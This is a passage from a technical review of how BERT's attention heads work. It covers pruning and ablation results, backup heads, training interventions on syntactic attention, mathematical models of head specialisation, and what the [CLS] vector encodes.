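Here $L(x)$ is the error on input $x$ and $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. The derivative gives a linear estimate of how much the error would change if the head were removed. Without the absolute value, a head that raises the error by 0.3 on one input and lowers it by 0.3 on another would seem unimportant. In layer 12, only the output for [CLS] has a nonzero gradient, so the score there measures only what the head adds to [CLS].

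When heads were removed from least to most important, BERT could lose up to 40% of them on MNLI without noticeable harm, about 50% on CoLA and MRPC, and 60% on SST-2. Removing more heads sharply reduced performance.

The drop is much smaller if the model can adapt. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) applied both methods to BERT on MNLI, with these accuracies:

| Heads left (of 144) | Ranked by importance score | Selected by trained gates |
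|---|---|---|
| 132 | 84.38 | 84.26 |
| 96 | 84.24 | 84.42 |
| 72 | 82.47 | 83.93 |
| 48 | 79.26 | 83.24 |
| 36 | 70.82 | 81.68 |
| 24 | 47.54 | 81.02 |
| 12 | 40.59 | 76.91 |

When heads are removed from the finished classifier by importance ranking until 12 are left, its accuracy is not far above the roughly 35% from always choosing the most common label. A model whose gates closed during training still reaches 77% with 12 heads. The finished classifier therefore depends on many heads whose loss a retrained one can compensate for.

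The gates' choice of heads may account for less of this than the retraining does. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed randomly chosen heads from BERT-base and then fine-tuned it. Losing half the heads cost an average of 0.9 points over four tasks. With 90% of them gone, accuracy on MNLI was still 75%, close to the 77% for 12 heads selected by gates. (The comparison is rough, because 90% leaves about 14 heads and the two scores come from different MNLI validation sets.)

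The choice of which heads to keep mattered more in translation. With 26 heads left in the whole model, choosing them with the gates of Voita and colleagues lowered the score by 0.7 BLEU points, while choosing them at random lowered it by between 1.26 and 2.14 points, depending on how many heads each part of the model kept.

### Classifying without attention in the last layers

When Michel and colleagues reduced layer 12 to one head, accuracy on MNLI fell by only 0.15 points, so a single row of attention weights was enough for [CLS] to collect its content in the final layer.

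Budhraja and colleagues removed every attention head from BERT's last layers before fine-tuning. In a layer without heads, [CLS] cannot receive information from any other token.

| Layers without any heads | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.69 | 91.22 | 91.66 | 92.88 |
| last 1 | 82.95 | 91.33 | 91.48 | 91.85 |
| last 3 | 82.58 | 90.85 | 89.20 | 92.31 |
| last 6 | 80.98 | 90.52 | 87.44 | 90.02 |
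| last 8 | 77.59 | 89.34 | 85.08 | 88.53 |

BERT can therefore learn to gather nearly everything needed for classification in [CLS] by layer 6, and by layer 11 the loss is a point or less. An ordinary classifier may not do the same, because fine-tuning could have made this happen in earlier layers once the later heads were gone. The last-layer [CLS] row is still a doubtful place to look for the reasons behind a label, since the model can do almost as well without that row.

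### Making attention uniform

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one head at a time in their fine-tuned models by making its attention weights uniform. On every task, disabling certain heads improved the score. The largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. They also disabled whole layers. This raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points when they disabled layer 1, but lowered it on QNLI and MNLI by up to 0.2 points.

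They conclude that BERT has far more parameters than it needs and can benefit from having attention disabled. The RTE result is much less impressive than it looks, though, because the validation set has only 277 sentence pairs. An increase of 3.2 points from 64.6% is nine more correct answers, 188 instead of 179.

Disabling layer 1 also gave the largest gain of the twelve layers. Suppose disabling a layer changes 30 of the 277 answers, and each change is equally likely to turn a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. The net gain would then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ answers. The best of 12 independent draws lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or about nine answers, so chance alone would typically produce a gain this large. If only 10 answers changed, the best layer would gain about five on average, and a gain of nine would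 be more surprising. Kovaleva and colleagues do not report how many changed. They also searched seven tasks to find their largest gain, which makes a lucky result even more likely.

Fine-tuning the same model again can change the score as much as removing heads. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, measured 63% on RTE with a standard deviation of 3 points over five runs. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports 66.2% with a spread of 3.6 points. Budhraja and colleagues left RTE, MRPC and STS-B out of their study because the results are noisy and unstable.

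On MRPC and RTE, disabling a randomly chosen head improved the score on average, so the gain does not depend on picking the best head. But all 144 tests for a task used the same fine-tuned model and the same validation set. If that model happened to score below the usual level, most small changes could raise the score. Repeating the test on several fine-tuned copies would show whether the gain is real. The safer conclusion is that making one head uniform usually lowers the score only slightly, if at all.

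#### The frame-semantic heads

Two heads in the pre-trained model had stood out for linking words that belong to the same described situation, such as "agitated" and "he". Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each of these heads in the fine-tuned models and found no loss of accuracy on any task. They infer that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this semantic information.

Disabling the two heads one at a time leaves no reason to think that either is essential for these tasks. The test doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because both heads seemed to do the same thing and each could have covered for the other. Other heads or the feed-forward steps might also carry the information.

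Disabling heads also showed that the STS-B and RTE models both relied on head 12 of layer 2 and head 1 of layer 4. In a sample of inputs, these heads gave high weights to words that occur in both sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a plausible way to judge their similarity, and a reasonable shortcut for judging entailment. Kovaleva and colleagues found no comparable explanation for the heads that mattered on other tasks.

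### Are the surviving heads the interpretable ones?

In translation models, the heads that remained after pruning had recognisable roles. Prasanna and colleagues looked for the same pattern in BERT-base. They fine-tuned it five times on each GLUE task, varying only the random starting weights of the classifier. In each run, they kept removing the heads and feed-forward steps with the lowest importance scores as long as the model retained at least 90% of its original performance.

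If some heads encoded knowledge that a task requires, the same heads should remain in every run. But agreement between runs was low. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences between runs could determine which ones were removed first.

Prasanna and colleagues then asked whether the heads that survived all five runs tended to have heterogeneous attention maps, the type that could reflect grammar or meaning. The correlation was practically zero, at 0.015, and rose only to 0.025 when they multiplied the weights by the lengths of the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed.

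The apparent conflict with the translation study arises because the two studies count different things. A positional head has a diagonal attention map, so Voita and colleagues class it as specialised, while Prasanna and colleagues do not class it as heterogeneous. Many syntactic heads also have diagonal maps, as did many of the important heads in BERT. The near-zero correlation shows that a heterogeneous map does not indicate importance, but it does not show that syntactic heads are unimportant. Testing that would require comparing how often heads that beat a position rule survive with how often the others do.

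The discarded parts of BERT were also surprisingly useful. Prasanna and colleagues built "bad" models from the components that pruning had removed, restored their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again. On MNLI the bad models reached 80% accuracy, the same as the "good" models made from the components that pruning had kept. On SST-2 they reached 86% against 87%, and on QNLI the gap was larger, at 77% against 89%. The bad models contained some good components, because the good models usually made up more than half of BERT and the researchers made the bad ones the same size.

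Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpreting what heads do is a poor guide to choosing which ones to prune. Their main test used a translation model. With 60% of its heads pruned, the model scored 28.99 BLEU when they kept more heads in the layers that earlier work had called important, and 28.78 when they kept fewer there. This tests the effect of a head's layer rather than its function, since they never compared removing syntactic heads with removing other heads from the same layers.

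In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all heads from BERT's middle layers hurt performance more than removing them from an equal number of layers at the two ends. When six layers lost their heads, accuracy on SST-2 was 87.8% for the middle layers and 92.3% for the outer ones. This weakly supports the idea that heads with several roles are useful, since they are most common in the middle layers of most fine-tuned models, but those layers also contain many other heads. Training a model while suppressing its syntactic attention is a more direct test.

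### One head on its own

In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) studied what one head can do without the others. They used a BERT with six layers instead of twelve, pre-trained on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs.

They froze the model up to the attention heads of the last layer. Each of the 12 heads outputs 64 numbers per token, and they trained a new classifier to predict masked tokens from all 768. Then, without retraining the classifier, they silenced all its inputs except the 64 from one head and masked the tokens of the validation texts one at a time.

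| Heads kept | Tokens predicted correctly at least once | Average accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 |

The average accuracy covers only the tokens in the middle column, which makes a single head look better than it is. The validation texts contain 28,273 different tokens. If we count the ones never predicted correctly as zero, one head averages about 0.5% and all twelve about 30%, a ratio of more than 50 to 1.

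Rosner and colleagues interpret the results as a division of labour. All the heads start from random weights and nothing assigns particular tokens to them, yet each comes to recognise its own subset. They call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term from physics. The subsets overlap a good deal. Tested separately, each head recognised about 3,507 tokens, and the 12 heads together recognised 13,243 different ones, so on average about three heads recognised each of these tokens.

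It is also doubtful whether the head is the right unit for this division. Rosner and colleagues got almost the same results by keeping 64 numbers chosen at random from all the heads. A random selection mixes parts of many heads, so if it works equally well, the figure of 3,507 is weak evidence of what a head does as a unit. The test may also underestimate what a head's output contains, because the classifier had learned to use all 768 inputs together and was not retrained on 64.

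They repeated the test on FewRel, a classification task with 64 labels for the relation between two things named in a sentence. After fine-tuning, they trained a single-layer classifier on the 768 numbers. With only one of these numbers left, it recognised on average about 4.5 of the 64 labels at least once. Its accuracy on those labels was 0.36, compared with 0.22 for random guessing among 4.5 labels. With 64 numbers, it recognised about 62 labels at least once.

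Recognising a label once in 70 test sentences is an easy standard to meet. Each label has the same number of test sentences, so a single number's accuracy over the whole task is about $4.5 \times 0.36 / 64 = 2.5\%$, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It therefore carries a little information about the label, but far too little to classify sentences. Rosner and colleagues note that they tested only one pre-trained model, with little training data, on one classification task.

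### Why a harmless removal proves little

The model may have been using a head even if removing it leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. For "great film", the scores of 2.0 for "positive" and −1.0 for "negative" differ by 3.0. Suppose that three heads each contribute 1.2 to this difference and that their contributions add up. Removing one of them lowers the difference to 1.8, so the model still predicts "positive".

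| Heads removed | Difference in scores | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 0.95 | positive |
| any one | 1.8 | 0.86 | positive |
| any two | 0.6 | 0.65 | positive |
| all three | −0.6 | 0.35 | negative |

Each head supplies 40% of the difference, but removing any one of them doesn't change the label. BERT behaves similarly on MNLI. Reducing one layer to a single head doesn't significantly reduce performance, but keeping only 12 heads across the whole model without retraining severely reduces it.

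Heads can also do some of the same work as the feed-forward steps. Prasanna and colleagues could prune all but 22% of the heads when they pruned nothing else, but had to keep 49% when they also pruned feed-forward steps. Many heads were therefore dispensable only while the feed-forward steps were intact.

#### Backup heads

The rest of a model may also compensate for a removed head, which hides the effect of removing it. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

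In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study how GPT-2 small, a text-generating model, completes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Three heads help to supply the recipient's name. In the intact model, the correct name leads the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the individual effects.

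They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head whenever the score measures each head separately in the intact model. The importance score $I_h$ is one such score. They instead measure a head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and look for an increase. This method ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

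Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. In their account, a later component already works against the main one in the intact model, and removing the main one merely ends this opposition. They write the later component's contribution as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main component's signal, 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. With invented values of $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the contribution is −1 in the intact model and rises to 1 after the removal, although nothing about the component itself has changed. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small fitted such a line, all with a negative slope. They add that setting a component to zero, or to its average, changes $\lambda$ by an amount that varies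 from input to input. The same method can therefore be a mild intervention on one sentence and a severe one on another.

On either account, the loss from removing a head can be much smaller than the head's contribution. These experiments all used text-generating models, and no one seems to have run a comparable search for backup heads in BERT. A more informative test than removing the direct-object head alone would be to remove it together with the other heads that link objects to verbs, and to compare the loss with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

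## Training experiments and mathematical models of specialisation

The twelve heads in a BERT layer have the same design, and nothing in the training procedure assigns them different roles. Yet after training, one head links objects to verbs while another attends to the previous token. Removing heads from a trained model doesn't show how these differences arise, or whether the model could have learned its task without them. Researchers have therefore changed how models are trained and analysed attention layers simple enough to solve mathematically.

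### Why identical heads stay identical

Take two heads in the same layer, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ stand for all their weights, including each head's part of the matrix that combines the outputs. The layer adds up the heads' contributions, so swapping the two heads changes nothing, and the error satisfies $L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(\theta_2, \theta_1)$. If both heads have the same weights $\theta$, their gradients must also be equal, and a training step with step size $\eta$ gives

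$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_2} = g, \qquad \theta_1' = \theta - \eta g = \theta_2' .$$

The heads are still identical after the step, so the same argument applies to every later step, and twelve such heads would never do more than one head could.

Only randomness that differs between heads can separate them. BERT has two sources of such randomness, the random starting weights and dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random during training. Choosing the training examples at random doesn't separate the heads, because every head gets the same examples.

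Once two heads differ slightly, the difference can grow quickly. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two nearly identical heads in one direction. Swapping the heads turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$ and leaves the error unchanged, so the error has no slope at $\delta = 0$. Close to that point, training changes $\delta$ at a rate proportional to $\delta$ itself, which gives

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{ct} .$$

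The heads become more alike if $c$ is negative and separate if it is positive, slowly at first and then abruptly. For example, a difference of 0.001 that doubles every 100 steps is about 0.03 after 500 steps and about 1 after 1,000.

Each of BERT's heads starts with its own random weights, so the heads differ from the outset, but none has a useful function yet. Heads in small text-generating models develop similarly. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked a measure of each head's complexity during training in two-layer models without feed-forward steps. The curves were similar at first, then diverged according to the type of head.

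### When syntactic attention appears

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked syntactic attention while BERT-base learned to predict masked words. They trained the model three times with different random starting weights and analysed the first 300,000 steps.

Their measure extends the test that Clark and colleagues used on a fully trained BERT, but counts attention in both directions at once. They pick the most accurate head for each grammatical relation and compute the share of all governors that these heads together find.

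The model's grasp of grammar was tested through its outputs, using BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. To score a sentence, each token is masked in turn, and the log-probabilities the model assigns to the masked tokens are added up. Random guessing would get 50%.

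Masked-word error fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the syntactic attention score jumped and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP jumped shortly afterwards. When copies of the model from each stage were fine-tuned on GLUE, results on most tasks improved at the same time as the syntactic attention score, before the jump on BLiMP.

The evidence for the order of the two jumps comes from these three runs. Five other BERT models also improved early on both measures, but their saved intermediate versions were too far apart in training to show which improvement came first.

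The measure is also not compared with a position rule, so part of the jump could come from new heads that attend to the previous or next word. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) illustrates this problem in a language model with 14 million parameters. One head's attention to words that resolve an ambiguity changed at about 2,000 training steps, and its attention to the previous word in general changed in a very similar way. The paper could show that the head favoured the disambiguating words only after subtracting its general attention to the previous word.

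### Suppressing and encouraging syntactic attention

Two jumps in succession don't prove that the first caused the second. Chen and colleagues therefore trained further models with an extra term in the error:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \Big( \max_h \alpha_{ij}^h + \max_h \alpha_{ji}^h \Big).$$

The sum covers all pairs of words that an automatic parser linked grammatically in the training text, and each maximum is over all 144 heads. A positive $\lambda$ penalises strong attention between linked words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs, with the BLiMP and GLUE scores multiplied by 100.

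| Syntactic attention | Error, 100,000 steps | Error, 300,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 | GLUE, 100,000 | GLUE, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 | 74 | 74 |
| suppressed | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67 | 62 | 69 | 73 |
| encouraged | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74 | 77 | 59 | 63 |
| suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 75 |

Neither of the two jumps clearly appeared when syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models averaged 12 points above guessing on BLiMP, compared with 25 for ordinary BERT. Each average has a standard error of 5 points, so the 13-point gap is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. The fully suppressed models showed no sign of catching up, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes suppression as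 delaying the ability that normally follows.

Sentence classification scores fell much less. The GLUE average was 5 points lower after 100,000 steps but only 1 point lower after 300,000. Fine-tuning followed the standard procedure, presumably without the penalty, so the models may have learned some syntactic attention then. Even so, most of what BERT needs for these tasks doesn't seem to depend on syntactic heads formed in pre-training.

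Encouraging syntactic attention left BLiMP scores about the same and lowered GLUE scores by 11 to 15 points. Among 25 separately trained BERT models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and either masked-word error or BLiMP scores. All 25 were ordinary BERTs, so this fits the idea that a model needs some syntactic attention but doesn't benefit from more once it has enough.

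#### Why intervening in training is stronger evidence

Inspecting a trained model can't show whether it uses a grammatical pattern, and removing heads can also mislead. Backup heads may compensate for a removed head and hide its contribution. Later layers may also have adapted to a signal they no longer need, so they fail when it is removed.

A penalty during training largely avoids both problems, because all the model's weights can adapt to doing without syntactic attention. If the model still does worse on grammar, training has not produced an equally good substitute. Chen and colleagues also lifted the penalty at different times, which shifted the jump in syntactic attention, and the jump in BLiMP scores still came after it.

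However, the penalty also acts on heads that merely attend to the next word, because many grammatically linked words are neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed model no longer gave most of its attention to the nearest words, so the damage could come from losing local attention in general. They acknowledge that something closely related to syntactic attention might be responsible. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would help separate the two explanations.

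#### Brief early suppression

Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty for only the first 3,000 steps made it appear earlier and more strongly once the penalty ended. After 100,000 steps, masked-word error was 1.75, slightly lower than ordinary BERT's 1.77. Chen and colleagues had chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest error at 100,000 steps, so some of the improvement may be due to luck. The improvement had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

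The length of the suppression matters more than this small gain suggests. Under the penalty, the error began to fall faster around step 6,000, apparently because the model was learning to use context from further away. Lifting the penalty around this time produced the worst models on every measure. Lifting it much later did less harm, but the jump in syntactic attention no longer occurred. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, and that a model that has fully adopted one doesn't easily switch to the other.

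### Encoders with fixed heads

If local attention does much of the work, heads may not need to learn where to attend. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tested this in translation models with six encoder layers of eight heads. In every layer, they fixed the attention weights of seven heads before training:

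- Three heads attend only to the current, previous or next token.
- Two spread their attention over the tokens further to the left or right, with most weight on the nearest.
- Two spread it over the whole sentence, with most weight near one end or the other.

The eighth head learned its attention pattern. The fixed heads still learned their value matrices, so training determined what information they passed on but not which tokens it came from. In another version, the eighth head always attended to the last token. The table gives translation quality in BLEU points.

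| Heads in each encoder layer | English–German | German–English | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 28.97 |
| 1 learned, no others | 23.87 | 30.17 | 25.03 |

With 2.9 million training sentences, fixing seven heads lowered translation scores between English and German by about 0.4 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. It raised scores for translation from Vietnamese by 3 points. Raganato and colleagues suspect that the Vietnamese model's 133,000 training sentences were too few for it to learn good attention patterns from scratch.

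The measured importance of the learned head depends on whether it is removed before or after training. Disabling it after training lowered the score by 0.6 points for English–German and 0.8 for German–English, but models trained with all eight heads fixed translated as well as those trained with one learned head.

The fixed encoders also matched the ordinary one on a test of subject–verb agreement, even when the subject and verb were far apart. This is compatible with the BERT experiment because a translation model also has a decoder, whose attention was still learned. When Raganato and colleagues reduced the decoder from six layers to one, fixing seven encoder heads significantly lowered the German–English score, by 0.7 points. The learned encoder head also helped the model choose between the meanings of ambiguous words.

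BERT has no decoder, so if all the heads in a BERT classifier were fixed, no head could select a word for its content. [CLS] would draw on the same positions in every text of a given length, wherever the decisive word was, although other layers could move some of the information to those positions. Several mathematical models deal with selection by content.

### Finding a few informative tokens

These models have one attention layer, no feed-forward step and no residual connection. Their inputs are random vectors instead of words, and the vectors are independent of each other apart from the hidden signal.

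*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* treats the case where one token determines the answer and its position varies from input to input. The paper derives its predictor from the [CLS] row of a single head:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda X k)_\ell \; (x_\ell \cdot v).$$

Here $X$ contains the $L$ token vectors $x_\ell$, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the head focuses. The head uses $k$ to locate the informative token and $v$ to read the answer from it. One fixed $k$ is enough because the [CLS] query is the same for every input, which in BERT is true only in layer 1.

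A linear predictor, which gives each position its own fixed weights, does little better on this task than always predicting zero. With ten tokens and the paper's settings, its squared error is only about 5% lower. The attention predictor's error can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible as the vectors get longer.

The paper also proves that training finds $k$ and $v$, but the proof replaces the softmax with a simpler function and assumes that training starts from a special set of points that depends on the unknown answer. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) restores the softmax and proves that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error, whereas linear attention cannot.

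#### Detecting a weak signal

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study a problem closer to sentence classification. In texts with the positive label, a few tokens contain a signal of strength $\theta$ hidden in random noise. Negative texts contain only noise. The head computes

$$f(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{softmax}(\beta X q)_\ell \; x_\ell ,$$

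and a linear classifier predicts the label from $f(X)$, much as BERT's classifier does from the [CLS] vector. The vector $q$ determines which tokens the head favours, and $\beta$ how strongly.

If $q$ is zero, the head averages all the tokens. Averaging over $L$ tokens divides the signal of a single token by $L$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{L}$, so the signal must be much stronger than $\sqrt{L}$ for reliable classification. If attention compares the tokens instead, a token with the signal has to score higher than the largest noise score, which is typically around $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ in a long text. For 128 tokens, $\sqrt{L}$ is 11.3 and $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is 3.1.

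Suppose that one token in 128 has a signal of strength 6, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and both labels are equally common. Even the best classifier based on the average is wrong about 40% of the time. A head that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token can reduce the error rate to about 1%.

The softmax matters here because raising one token's weight lowers the others'. Barnfield and colleagues prove that if a function such as the sigmoid were applied to each token separately instead, the signal would again have to grow with $\sqrt{L}$. Their proof doesn't cover a sigmoid whose threshold rises with the length of the text.

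They also show how a head can start to learn this. When all weights start at zero, the classifier learns a little about the signal from the plain average in the first training step. The second step uses this to turn $q$ towards the signal. With enough data, $q$ lines up almost perfectly with the signal, but badly chosen step sizes can turn it in the opposite direction, and a poorly aligned head can do worse than averaging.

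This explains how [CLS] could pick out one decisive word in a long review. It doesn't show that BERT does so in its last layer, where the pre-trained model spreads attention from [CLS] over many tokens. The selection could happen in earlier layers, in a few sharply focused heads, or only after fine-tuning. Because the explanation comes from a model with a single head, it also doesn't cover how heads divide up their work.

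### How several heads divide up the signals

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, extend this kind of model to $H$ heads. One token in each input contains a mixture of several hidden signals, and the layer has to reproduce that token's vector by averaging the outputs of its heads:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{softmax}(X k_h)_\ell \; x_\ell .$$

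The heads differ only in their vectors $k_h$, which start with random values. In one example with two heads, the informative token always contains the first signal and also a second signal whose sign is random. Both heads soon align with the first signal and remain alike for a while. They then separate along the second signal, with one favouring tokens where it is positive and the other tokens where it is negative.

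In their simulation with vectors of 10,000 numbers, the common phase began at about time 1 and the separation at about time 10, where time is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. The delay fits the exponential growth described earlier. Two random vectors of length $D$ start with an overlap of roughly $1/\sqrt{D}$, here 0.01, so the time the overlap takes to become large grows with $\log D$.

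With more signals, the heads separate first along the signal that varies most between inputs, then along the next, and so on. With three signals and eight heads, each head learned a different combination of signs, one for each signal (such as positive, negative, positive), rather than specialising in a single signal. Mixed roles can therefore arise even in a very simple layer, which may be relevant to the many BERT heads that fit several descriptions at once.

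The model offers a reason why syntactic attention in BERT could appear suddenly after thousands of steps with little visible change. It can't predict when this happens or explain why grammar is involved. Its tokens have no grammatical links and their order carries no information, so neither a direct-object head nor a previous-word head could develop.

It also explains why some heads are redundant. When the signals can combine in only a few ways, the error stops falling once there are enough heads to cover those combinations. Sagitova and colleagues find that heads which don't match the current input do harm, because an ordinary softmax forces them to contribute to the layer's average. The harm shrinks if an extra term in the softmax's denominator lets a head's weights sum to less than 1. This has the same effect as the artificial key with a zero value vector that removed attention sinks from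 text-generating models.

BERT can already get much the same effect by attending to [SEP], whose value vectors are short. It can also shrink a head's output with the matrix that combines the heads. Its redundant heads should therefore do less harm than those in the mathematical model. This fits the removal experiments, which found no clear gain in accuracy from disabling heads.

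## What the classification token's vector contains

Attention heads can affect a BERT classifier's label only through the final [CLS] vector. Writers often call this vector a summary of the sentence. How accurate that description is depends on whether the model is fine-tuned, and for which task.

### Before fine-tuning

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested the [CLS] vector of pre-trained BERT on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For each pair they computed the cosine similarity of the two sentences' vectors,

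$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

and correlated the results with the ratings. They did the same for the average of BERT's final token vectors, and for the average of GloVe vectors, which ignore context. They also used these sentence vectors, unchanged, as inputs to a simple classifier that they trained on seven classification tasks. The last row shows Sentence-BERT, their own version of BERT-base, which they fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors.

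| Sentence vector | Similarity (rank correlation × 100) | Classification (% correct) | Film reviews only (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of GloVe vectors | 61.3 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| average of BERT vectors | 54.8 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| [CLS] vector of BERT | 29.2 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.9 | 87.4 | 89.0 |

The [CLS] vector is by far the worst for similarity, but with a trained classifier it does almost as well as the average of all BERT vectors, and better than GloVe. Reimers and Gurevych explain that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, whereas a classifier can weight some more than others. Suppose the first of a vector's two numbers is large for every sentence and the second reflects the sentiment. A positive review at (10, 1) and a negative one at (10, −1) then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a classifier that uses only the second number separates them perfectly.

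Pre-training doesn't directly train BERT to arrange [CLS] vectors by meaning. Next-sentence prediction trains the vector to show whether two passages belong together, and it doesn't penalize very different vectors for two sentences with the same meaning. This can't fully explain why [CLS] vectors score below GloVe on similarity, because averaged BERT vectors do too, even though masked-word prediction trains the final vectors of ordinary tokens. Cosine similarity seems to suit raw BERT vectors badly, whichever tokens they come from.

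Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. Their warning therefore holds for comparing sentences by cosine similarity, but it is too pessimistic for classification.

### Models without next-sentence prediction

To test whether next-sentence prediction is needed, Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) pre-trained models the size of BERT-base with and without it. They report the median of five runs for each.

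| Pre-training input | Next-sentence prediction | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two passages | yes | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| two single sentences | yes | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| continuous text from one document | no | 84.7 | 92.7 |

Dropping next-sentence prediction did no harm, as the 0.2 points lost on SST-2 amount to about two of the 872 validation sentences. Input length mattered more, since pairs of single sentences gave worse results than pairs of longer passages. Devlin and colleagues had found that dropping the task clearly hurt performance on question answering, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the models trained without it still received two separate passages as input.

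*DefSent* (2021) notes that RoBERTa has no [CLS] token and uses its start-of-sentence token instead. Pre-training does not train that token's final vector to summarize the input, so there is even less reason than in BERT to use the vector without fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning makes the vector a summary

For one training example, the gradient of the classification error $L$ with respect to the final [CLS] vector $C$ is

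$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial C} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)\, W_k ,$$

if we leave out the extra tanh layer. Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of label $k$, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and $W_k$ is the classifier's row of weights for that label. For a positive review and two labels, this becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial C} = -\,p_{\text{neg}}\,(W_{\text{pos}} - W_{\text{neg}}) .$$

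Training changes BERT's weights to reduce the error, which for a sentence labelled positive pushes $C$ in the direction $W_{\text{pos}} - W_{\text{neg}}$. The push is proportional to $p_{\text{neg}}$, the probability the model assigns to "negative", so it weakens as the prediction improves. For "great film", with a probability of 0.95 for "positive", $p_{\text{neg}}$ is only 0.05.

With two labels, the classifier uses only one direction in the 768-dimensional space to tell them apart. Fine-tuning on film reviews doesn't train the vector to include information about the plot or lead actor unless it helps predict the sentiment. The vector therefore summarizes whatever distinguishes the labels, and a different task would produce a different summary of the same sentence.

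The [CLS] position is suitable for measuring sentence similarity when BERT is fine-tuned for that task. Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned BERT so that the cosine similarity of two [CLS] vectors matched human ratings from STS-B. The correlation with those ratings reached 86.6 on the validation set, whereas the raw [CLS] vector had scored 16.5 on the test set.

#### What pre-training and fine-tuning each contribute

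Kovaleva and colleagues compared three versions of BERT-base: one pre-trained but not fine-tuned, one trained on the task from random weights, and one pre-trained and then fine-tuned. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each version.

| Task | Not fine-tuned | Trained from random weights | Fine-tuned from pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| MNLI | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |
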